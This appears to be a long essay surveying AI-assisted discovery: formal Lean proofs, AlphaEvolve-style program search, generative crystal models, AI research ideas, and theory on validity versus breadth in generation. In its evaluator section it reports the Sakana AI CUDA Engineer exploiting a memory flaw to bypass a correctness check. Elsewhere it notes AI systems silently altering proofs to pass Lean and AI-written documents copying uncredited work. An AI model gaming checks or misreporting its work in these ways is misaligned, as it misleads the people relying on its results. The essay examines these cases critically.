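OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a search that used this freedom. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI asked some groups of AI agents to prove that this never happens and others to prove that it can. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then put their most useful insights into new prompts. After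 about 88 hours, a group of around 10,000 agents found a proof that a fluid that starts at rest can break down under a smooth outside force. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note. There was no paper, because a prose version had run to more than 250,000 pages. No referee could have read that, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof within a day. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

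1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is the one in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had already examined.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a different proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The draft had no Lean version to check. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

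#### How new is the Riemann proof?

The theorem is new in the sense that nobody had proved it before. The method's novelty is harder to judge. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), Alpöge traces it to Stepanov's method, an established way of proving a related result about curves. Stepanov's method had no obvious equivalent for whole numbers, and Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea for imitating it there.

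In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador writes that many people had expected a proof to need some deep new insight, but that mathematicians have so far found no fundamentally new mathematics in this one. Zador, who is not a mathematician, compares the approach to the brute-force search that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. In Boden's terms, that sounds more like combining and exploring than transforming. If so, the proof illustrates Wiggins's point that a search within the old rules can find something everybody else had missed.

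#### Proving the wrong thing

Comparing the statements is necessary because Lean code can prove something other than what its readers assume. In the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, many with Lean code. In a passage that the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, Buzzard counts 290 results with code and finds that in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper sets out a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily conclude that Lean has confirmed its main result.

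A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it supposedly translates. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof. An AI system can change the argument, without saying so, to produce code that Lean will accept. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often ordinary translations go wrong.

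Their objection does not undermine the theorem. If the formal statement is right and the kernel accepts the code, the theorem is true, even if the written argument has a gap. But mathematicians who want to learn the method will read the written version, and the Lean check does not guarantee that this version is sound.

#### A hole in the checker

A proof can also pass because the checker has a bug. The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", made with AI assistance, that Lean accepted. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the disproof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel that made it possible to prove any false statement. It also passed a week-old version of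 nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated bug in nanoda.

Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of the bug report. Repairs like this do not limit novelty, because they exclude only invalid arguments. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, as de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, assuming ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision.

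This protection mattered for the Riemann proof. The Collatz disproof had worked by sending code directly to the kernel, bypassing Lean's usual first round of checks. According to Maier, parts of Alpöge's code also skip those checks, so volunteers ran several kernels on it.

#### Valid but not understood

A valid proof can still be a poor explanation. Buzzard said of the Riemann proof, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). Alpöge has not mastered large parts of the argument, though he expects mathematicians to simplify it greatly.

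Rewarding a search only for passing the kernel does not steer it toward short or illuminating proofs. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom McBurnett also quotes, wants the profession to focus less on being first to a proof and more on digesting it, until each result has "its right proof rather than its first proof". No checker measures whether a proof is the right one, so mathematicians will have to judge that themselves.

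### Programs that a computer can score

Many problems ask for the best possible object of some kind, such as the densest packing or the fastest piece of code. A computer can often score a proposed answer even when nobody knows how to find the best one. FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, use language models to write programs that construct answers. In outline, from the descriptions in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve works like this:

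1. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any proposed program.
2. AlphaEvolve selects some of the better programs found so far and puts them in a prompt.
3. A language model writes altered versions.
4. The evaluator runs and scores them.
5. The best of the correct programs join the stored population, and the loop repeats from step 2.

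If AlphaEvolve kept only the highest-scoring programs, they might soon all be near-copies of one program. It therefore divides the population into "islands" that evolve largely separately, or uses a MAP-Elites grid with descriptors such as program length and complexity.

#### A record in eight dimensions

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. There are 3⁸, or 6,561, points with eight coordinates that are each 0, 1 or 2. Three points form a line if, in every coordinate, their values are all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of points that contains no line, and mathematicians want to know how large one can be. The largest known in eight dimensions had 496 points until 2023, when Romera-Paredes and colleagues reported that FunSearch had found one with 512.

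Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a computer can confirm that 512 points form a cap set by checking all 130,816 pairs. Novelty is just as easy to establish, because a cap set of 512 points must be new to the published literature if the record was 496, and nobody has to search for something similar.

The language model wrote a function that ranks points instead of listing the points itself. A fixed program added points in that order and skipped any that would complete a line, so every output was a valid cap set. Building in a validity rule had made Skinnider's molecules worse because it changed the mixture of molecules in a large collection. A distorted mixture does no harm in the cap set problem because only the largest set matters.

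Other groups have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems.

#### When the score is wrong

These searches depend on the evaluator, which is often difficult to write. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts working with AlphaEvolve spent months discovering constraints they had not thought to specify. Many details of an experiment became clear to them only once they saw early results. An evaluator has to include even the constraints a chemist would take for granted, such as that a reaction vessel should not melt.

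An evaluator can also have a loophole. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used a similar evolutionary loop to speed up code for graphics processors. Sakana reported that some programs ran 10 to 100 times faster. Outside readers tested the code and found that some of the gains were not real. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code used memory, which sometimes let programs avoid the correctness check.

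Those programs were record-breaking discoveries if judged by score alone. QDAIF had a milder form of the same problem when its judge overrated some stories. A search that tries many strange candidates is more likely to find a real improvement, but also more likely to find a flaw in the test, so a surprisingly high score is a reason to examine the program by hand.

### Crystals

Software can estimate whether a proposed crystal would be stable, but it cannot prove that the crystal exists. A laboratory can try to make it, which takes much longer. MatterGen, a generative model from Microsoft, proposes new inorganic crystals by starting from a random arrangement of atoms and gradually refining it. Researchers judge such models by the share of their output that is stable, unique and novel.

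*MatterGen* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2023) defines stability by energy, calculated with density functional theory (DFT), a standard approximation to the quantum mechanics of electrons. The software first moves the atoms into a nearby arrangement with lower energy. It then compares the crystal's energy per atom with the convex hull, the lowest energy that known materials of the same overall composition could reach, either as one compound or as a mixture. A crystal counts as stable if its energy is less than 0.1 electronvolts (eV) per atom above the hull. For example, if the hull is at −6.00 eV per atom, a crystal at −5.93 passes and one at −5.85 fails.

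A crystal above the hull could in principle break down into something else, but many such materials last indefinitely. Diamond, for example, is less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure. *AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* (2026) describes a form of hafnium oxide, useful in electronics, that typically lies about 0.05 eV per atom above the most stable form. A limit of zero would exclude it, whereas 0.1 keeps it and leaves some room for errors in the calculation. The limit is a convention that researchers apply as a hard rule, but they set it loosely to avoid excluding useful materials.

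Uniqueness and novelty mean much the same as they do for molecules, except that a novel crystal must be missing from a reference collection wider than the training set. In the first version of the MatterGen paper, this collection held 1,081,850 structures. Microsoft reports that 38.57% of MatterGen's output passes all three tests when the user specifies no chemistry or property. Trained on the same small dataset as CDVAE, the best earlier model, MatterGen had a pass rate 1.8 times as high as CDVAE's. Training on a larger dataset multiplied MatterGen's pass rate by 1.6.

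A method can produce stable, novel crystals at a high rate without being inventive. *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* (2025) compares MatterGen and three other generative models with much simpler methods. One of these, ion exchange, takes a known crystal and swaps an element for a chemically similar one. It produced stable, novel crystals at a higher rate than the generative models, but many of them closely resembled known compounds. The generative models were better at proposing new structural frameworks, which this rate does not measure.

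#### Was TaCr2O6 new?

In January 2025, the MatterGen team reported that a laboratory had made a material proposed by the model, the tantalum chromium oxide TaCr2O6. MatterGen had placed the two metals in a regular pattern, but in the laboratory's sample they were mixed at random over the same positions, which chemists call disorder.

*Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026) argues that this material was not new. Chemists had reported a disordered oxide with the same crystal structure and equal amounts of the two metals in 1971, and others worked out its structure in 1972. The two published structures look different at first but match when one is rotated 90 degrees.

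Juelsholt also reanalysed the team's X-ray measurements. The original analysis had set the atoms' thermal motion to zero, which is physically impossible, and this distorted the estimated amounts of each metal. When Juelsholt allowed for realistic motion, the sample's estimated composition was closer to that of the old compound than to the predicted one.

| Material | Tantalum, share of metal atoms | Chromium, share of metal atoms |
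|---|---|---|
| Oxide known since 1971 | 50% | 50% |
| MatterGen's proposal | 33% | 67% |
| Sample, as reanalysed by Juelsholt | 43% | 57% |

The estimate for the sample has a stated uncertainty of about two percentage points. Juelsholt warns that the estimate may still be wrong because the published data do not describe the instrument. However, other plausible assumptions about the atoms' motion gave a similar result.

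The claim in Juelsholt's title that "MatterGen predicts compounds from the training dataset" is too strong. The training data contained three structures with equal amounts of tantalum and chromium, each with the metals arranged in a regular pattern. The disordered compound from 1971 was in the reference collection for the novelty test. None of these had the proportions that MatterGen proposed, and Juelsholt agrees that nobody had reported that exact composition.

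The novelty test failed more subtly. DFT software needs a definite element at every position, so databases represent a disordered material by one or more regular patterns. A program that compares structures then counts another pattern, or a slightly different proportion of elements, as a new crystal. Because tantalum and chromium can mix in a continuous range of proportions within this structure, the number of "novel" compounds is unlimited, just as changing one atom in a known drug gives a "novel" molecule.

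Juelsholt suggests that a new proportion should count as a discovery if nobody had considered that combination of elements, structure or range before, or if the exact proportion greatly improves some property. TaCr2O6 meets neither condition. Chemists already knew that these metals mix over this range. The team wanted a material that resists compression, but measured a resistance of 169 gigapascals, while the known compound reaches 181. Juelsholt adds that a good model should have proposed the known compound instead. This complaint is weaker, because a novelty filter is supposed to remove known compounds even when the model proposes them.

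The case concerns one material, though it was the one the team chose to make. Juelsholt found no known compounds among MatterGen's other published proposals, except some iron oxides that the team had already said were probably ordered versions of disordered materials. Juelsholt did not contact the team before publishing.

#### GNoME and the robot laboratory

The argument over MatterGen repeats an earlier one about GNoME, a Google DeepMind system. In 2023, its developers reported 2.2 million new crystals and identified about 380,000 as the most stable. Two materials scientists, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known materials, and thousands were unlikely to be of practical use because they contained scarce radioactive elements.

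GNoME's developers pointed out that other laboratories had independently made 736 of its structures. This is good evidence that the energy calculations identify crystals that can exist, but not that those crystals are new, since someone had already made them.

The A-Lab, a robot laboratory in California, tried to make predicted materials and reported dozens of successes. Leeman and colleagues reviewed its data in 2024 and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They judged that about two-thirds of the successes were probably known disordered compounds, which the software had misidentified as new ones with regular patterns. Juelsholt later described the same mistake in MatterGen. Making a material does not settle whether it is new, so someone who knows the older literature still has to identify the product.

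### Research ideas

A proposal for an experiment can't be checked by calculating an energy or verifying a proof, so researchers usually ask experts to judge it. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) did this in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*. They recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, some to write new research ideas and others to review ideas without knowing whether a person or a language model had produced them. Another model rewrote all the ideas in a uniform style so that the prose would not reveal the source.

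Reviewers scored the ideas on a scale of 1 to 10. The model's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The model's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61). The human ideas may not have been the researchers' best, since most of them came up with an idea on the spot for the study. The model also dates from 2024, so the result is a poor guide to what current models can do.

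When Si and colleagues had the model generate 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct. Its novelty scores don't reflect this repetition because reviewers who score ideas one at a time can't detect it.

#### Carrying the ideas out

In a 2025 follow-up, Si and colleagues tested whether the reviewers' judgments predicted results. They randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 researchers, who spent more than 100 hours on average carrying it out and wrote a short paper about it. Other experts reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

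Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on novelty, excitement and effectiveness. The model's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. Some of what reviewers had first judged new and promising evidently only sounded good on paper. The study covers one field and a modest number of projects, but it took over 4,000 hours of skilled work. Such a test takes far too much work to use as a reward in training, where a model may need many thousands of judgments.

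#### Copied ideas

Even the novelty scores depend on what the reviewers have read. Gupta and Pruthi tested this in 2025 by asking 13 experts to look for plagiarism in 50 AI-written research documents. The experts found that 12 of the documents either paraphrased earlier work, with every step of the method matching, or borrowed heavily from it. The documents did not credit these sources.

Reviewers don't normally search for an idea's origin unless something makes them suspicious, so an ordinary review could have rated some of these documents as highly original. Automatic plagiarism detectors were also inadequate, because they look mainly for matching text and a language model can easily describe somebody else's method in new words.

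## Whether a generator can be both always valid and broad

The losses of diversity described so far come from particular training methods, prompts and searches, and a better method might avoid them. Computer scientists have also asked whether any program that learns from examples must give up variety to stop making mistakes. Their proofs concern validity (producing only acceptable outputs) and breadth (producing much of the range of them).

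### Generation in the limit

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes the problem as a game between a generator and an adversary. A "language" here is any infinite set of strings, such as all valid SMILES strings or all even numbers. Both players know the list of candidate languages (L₁, L₂, L₃, ...), which may be infinite.

1. The adversary secretly chooses one language from the list, called K.
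2. On each turn, the adversary shows one string from K. The order is up to the adversary, but every string in K must appear eventually.
3. The generator replies with a string that the adversary has not yet shown.

The generator succeeds if, from some turn onwards, all its replies belong to K. It gets no feedback on whether a reply was right, so it may never be able to detect that it has stopped making mistakes. Membership of K is a hard rule, and novelty means only that a reply differs from the examples shown so far.

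The generator can succeed without identifying K. Suppose every candidate is a sequence of evenly spaced whole numbers that continues upward forever, and some candidates have a first number while others also extend downward forever. If the adversary shows 10 and 16, any candidate that contains both also contains 22, 28 and 34, so the generator can safely reply with any of those. Yet no method can always identify K in this family. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin showed that identification is impossible for most interesting families. Decades later, Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation is possible for every countable family, meaning any family whose members can be put in a numbered list.

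On turn t, their method looks at the first t candidates and discards any that lack a string the adversary has shown. A remaining candidate is critical if it lies inside every remaining candidate before it on the list. The critical candidates are therefore nested, and the method replies with a string from the last and smallest. For each earlier candidate that does not contain all of K, the adversary must at some point show a string that rules it out, so K eventually becomes critical and stays so. From then on, the smallest critical candidate is K or a part of K, so every reply is valid.

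The method cannot detect when it has reached K, so it keeps moving to smaller candidates. Suppose L₁ is all the positive whole numbers, and each later Lᵢ consists of the numbers from 1 to i and all multiples of 2ⁱ. The adversary chooses L₁ as K and counts upwards from 1.

| Turn | Shown so far | Smallest critical candidate | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | All positive whole numbers | 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 and multiples of 4 | 4 |
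| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 to 3 and multiples of 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 to 4 and multiples of 16 | 16 |

Every reply is valid, but the generator only ever produces powers of 2. Of the first 1,000 numbers in K, it produces nine.

### Covering everything

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) asked in *On the Limits of Language Generation* whether a generator can avoid mistakes without narrowing its output in this way. In their version, the examples are random samples from a distribution that gives every string in K positive probability. The trained generator is also a distribution, and its support is the set of strings it gives positive probability.

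They call a generator consistent if the chance that its support includes an invalid string or a training example falls to zero as the number of examples, n, grows. It has breadth if

Pr[support ⊇ K \ Sₙ] → 1

where Sₙ is the set of training examples and K \ Sₙ is everything else in K. A generator with both properties must end up with a support that matches the unseen part of K exactly.

Kalavasis and colleagues proved that a generator that writes one token at a time, as language models do, cannot be both always valid and broad for any family in which identification is impossible. Roughly, this is because a generator that matched K exactly could be used to identify K. Later work extended the result.

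In one example of the conflict from the original game, the candidates for K are the set of all whole numbers, the whole numbers from −1 up, those from −2 up, and so on. The adversary shows numbers from −1 up until the generator covers exactly that range. The generator must do this eventually, because that range could be K. The adversary then shows −2, waits until the generator covers exactly the numbers from −2 up, shows −3, and so on. Over the whole game the adversary shows every whole number, so K is all of them, but the generator repeatedly covers only a range that leaves out infinitely many. Validity alone would have been easy, since the generator could have kept naming larger numbers.

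This definition of breadth is very strict, because a generator fails if there is even one valid string it can never produce. Kalavasis and colleagues also tried allowing it to miss any finite number of valid strings, but the result was still negative for generators whose set of possible outputs eventually stops changing.

In another respect, the definition is lenient, because it counts a joke as covered even if its probability is one in a billion. A language model sampled without truncation gives every string at least a tiny probability, so it has full breadth by this definition and is never consistent. Kalavasis and colleagues call a lack of breadth "mode collapse", but the collapse that preference training causes is mostly a change in how often outputs appear, which their theorem does not address.

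### Covering half

Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, measure breadth as a fraction instead. They put the strings in a fixed order, such as order of importance, and find what share of the first N strings in K the generator ever produces. The lower density is the smallest value that this share keeps coming arbitrarily close to as N grows. Among the positive whole numbers, for example, the powers of 2 have a lower density of zero and the even numbers have a lower density of 1/2.

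Kleinberg and Wei's first method guaranteed a lower density of at least 1/8. Later in 2025, their paper *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* raised the guarantee to 1/2 for every countable family, and the generator still eventually stops making mistakes.

No generator that follows fixed rules can guarantee more than half of K's strings, even if it knows K from the start. The adversary can always show the earliest string that neither player has used, and the generator can do no better than take the next one, so they divide the strings equally. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), Kleinberg and Wei note that with C replies per turn the benchmark becomes C/(C+1), so a generator with nine replies can take nine of every ten strings.

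A density of half is therefore much better than it sounds, because the strings the generator misses are ones the adversary showed first, which could no longer count as new. The shortfall is more serious if the adversary may leave out part of K. If the examples have lower density α in K, the best possible guarantee is α/2, so a generator shown only a fifth of the language may cover only a tenth of it.

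In *Dense Language Generation Made Simple*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) also reach one half with a small change to the original method. Their generator waits much longer before it considers candidates further down the list, and always replies with the earliest unused string in its current guess. In the powers-of-2 example, the adversary would have shown 11, which L₁₀ lacks, by the time the generator considered L₁₀. The generator would therefore keep guessing L₁ and would not skip most of the numbers.

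Cai and colleagues also show that a generator that makes some choices at random can guarantee 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, if the adversary must fix the order of the examples in advance. The generator can achieve the same guarantee for any finite number of rankings of the strings at once, which would matter if users disagreed about which outputs were important.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that letting a generator keep making occasional mistakes does not always help it cover more. The paper constructs a family, too large to fit in a numbered list, for which a generator can eventually stop making mistakes but cannot guarantee a density above zero. Letting it make mistakes forever, however often, does not improve that guarantee. For some other families of this size, however, a generator can succeed only if it is allowed to keep making mistakes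 at some minimum rate.

### Covering every region

A generator can cover a good share of K overall and still miss whole parts of it. For example, it might produce half of all jokes but none about cats. To detect such gaps, Kleinberg and Wei represent strings as points in space, as embeddings do, and measure coverage inside boxes. Their measure, lower Banach density, is high only if the generator covers a good share of K in every box that contains enough of K.

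This is much harder to guarantee. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) showed that some countable families force the local density to zero, even when the points lie along a line. The adversary begins with strings from a small candidate inside K, and the generator has to stay within that candidate in case it is the whole language. The adversary then shows a string from the layer of new strings that a slightly larger candidate adds. This makes the rest of the layer safe to use, but the adversary has already taken its first string. If a region contains m strings from a layer, the generator can count on at most m/2 of them, rounded down. In a region of four strings, the generator gets two if the strings come from two layers of two, but none if each comes from a different layer.

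In their November 2026 paper, Kleinberg and Wei worked out the best possible local density for every target language on a line. This density can be anything from 0 to 1/2, depending on the other candidates, and a single generator can achieve the best density for every target.

With two or more dimensions, there may be no single best generator. Kleinberg and Wei construct a family with one special language, K₀. One generator guarantees a local density of at least 1/4 if K₀ is the target, and a different generator guarantees at least 1/2 if the target is any other language in the family. But if a single generator guarantees x for K₀ and y for all the others, then

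x + y ≤ 1/2

A generator that achieves 1/4 for K₀ can therefore guarantee at most 1/4 for the others, and one that achieves 1/2 for the others guarantees nothing for K₀. Roughly, this is because each square of four neighbouring points gives the generator only one useful reply, which can improve coverage of either wide, flat boxes or tall, narrow ones, but not both. The generator has to choose before it can tell from the examples which kind matters.

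Kleinberg and Wei conclude that designers must decide which targets to prioritise before they optimise a generator, and compare this to balancing users' conflicting preferences. The comparison is reasonable, but they built this family to produce the conflict. They also prove that for families with a simpler structure, one generator can get arbitrarily close to 1/2 for every target, provided that boxes with very few strings for their size do not count. Nobody has shown which kind of family resembles the stories or jokes people ask for.

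### Novelty against quality

These theorems treat every valid string as equally good and every unseen one as equally new. Lav Varshney's theorem, in *Mathematical limit theorems for computational creativity* (2019), lets quality and novelty vary by degree. It covers creativity that combines familiar elements, and measures novelty by Bayesian surprise, the relative entropy (KL divergence) between the distribution of existing works and the same distribution after adding the new work.

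Suppose a collection has nine puns and one riddle, and someone adds another riddle. The share of riddles rises from 10% to about 18%, and the surprise is about 0.03. If the collection has 90 puns and ten riddles, adding one riddle gives a surprise of only about 0.0004. The same work therefore counts as less novel in a mature field than in a young one.

Varshney proved that the novelty a system can achieve at a given level of quality is limited, and that the limit depends on the field's maturity. On average, a system at the limit can increase novelty only by lowering quality. The limit has a similar form to a standard result about communication, which gives the most information a sender can transmit with given resources.

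In *A Banal Account of a Safety-Creativity Tradeoff in Generative AI*, Varshney and Varshney (2023) apply the theorem to safety. A safety rule constrains what a system may produce, which shrinks the range of novelty and quality an ideal system can reach. However, a rule that excludes only outputs nobody wanted removes very little of value. Varshney and Varshney also note that people are often more creative under constraints, which is part of the idea behind SemEval's constrained jokes.

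The theorem sets a limit only on the best possible systems. A system below the limit can improve in both respects, and it is hard to know how far below it a real model is. Schapiro and colleagues cite Varshney's result to explain why their edited models' ideas became more original but less useful. In the unedited models' answers, surprise correlated negatively with usefulness (−0.64), more strongly than originality did. But Schapiro and colleagues did not show that the models were at the limit, so a better editing method might have avoided some of the loss in usefulness.

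### Models that receive corrections

The results on generation in the limit assume unlimited examples, and most of them don't say in advance how many a generator needs before it can always be right. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give such a number only for a finite list of candidate languages. The languages must also be infinite, whereas the set of all stories under 1,000 words is finite. These results therefore neither guarantee that any real model will become reliable nor rule out one that covers every good short story.

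Most of the proofs also let the adversary choose the worst possible order of examples, while a model's training data comes from people who aren't trying to mislead it. But Kalavasis and colleagues found the same conflict between consistency and full breadth when examples are drawn at random, so this difference matters less for that result.

The lack of corrections matters more. In all these games, the generator receives only valid strings. Kalavasis and colleagues show that if it also receives negative examples, meaning strings labeled invalid, it can achieve both consistency and full breadth for every countable family. In the example with whole numbers, the generator could cover all of them until it received −3 as a negative example, and then cover only the numbers from −2 up.

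Some later papers let the generator query whether a particular string belongs to K. Querying a string that only one of two candidates contains rules out at least one of them. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) uses this to show that, for a finite family, a generator with f queries needs no more examples than it would for the hardest subfamily with f fewer candidates. *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback* (2025) proves that with unlimited queries, a generator can succeed for some families that are otherwise impossible. But *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (2026) describes a family for which a generator can settle on valid output yet cannot certify that it has done so, even with queries.

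Kalavasis and colleagues take their result as evidence that feedback after pretraining can reduce false statements while limiting the loss of breadth. This argument is strongest when the feedback comes from a checker, because a failed proof is a negative example. It is weaker when the feedback comes from comparisons, because a joke that loses a comparison may still be good.

Perfect feedback makes breadth possible but does not guarantee it. GX-Chen and colleagues found that ordinary training can still settle on one of two equally rewarded answers.
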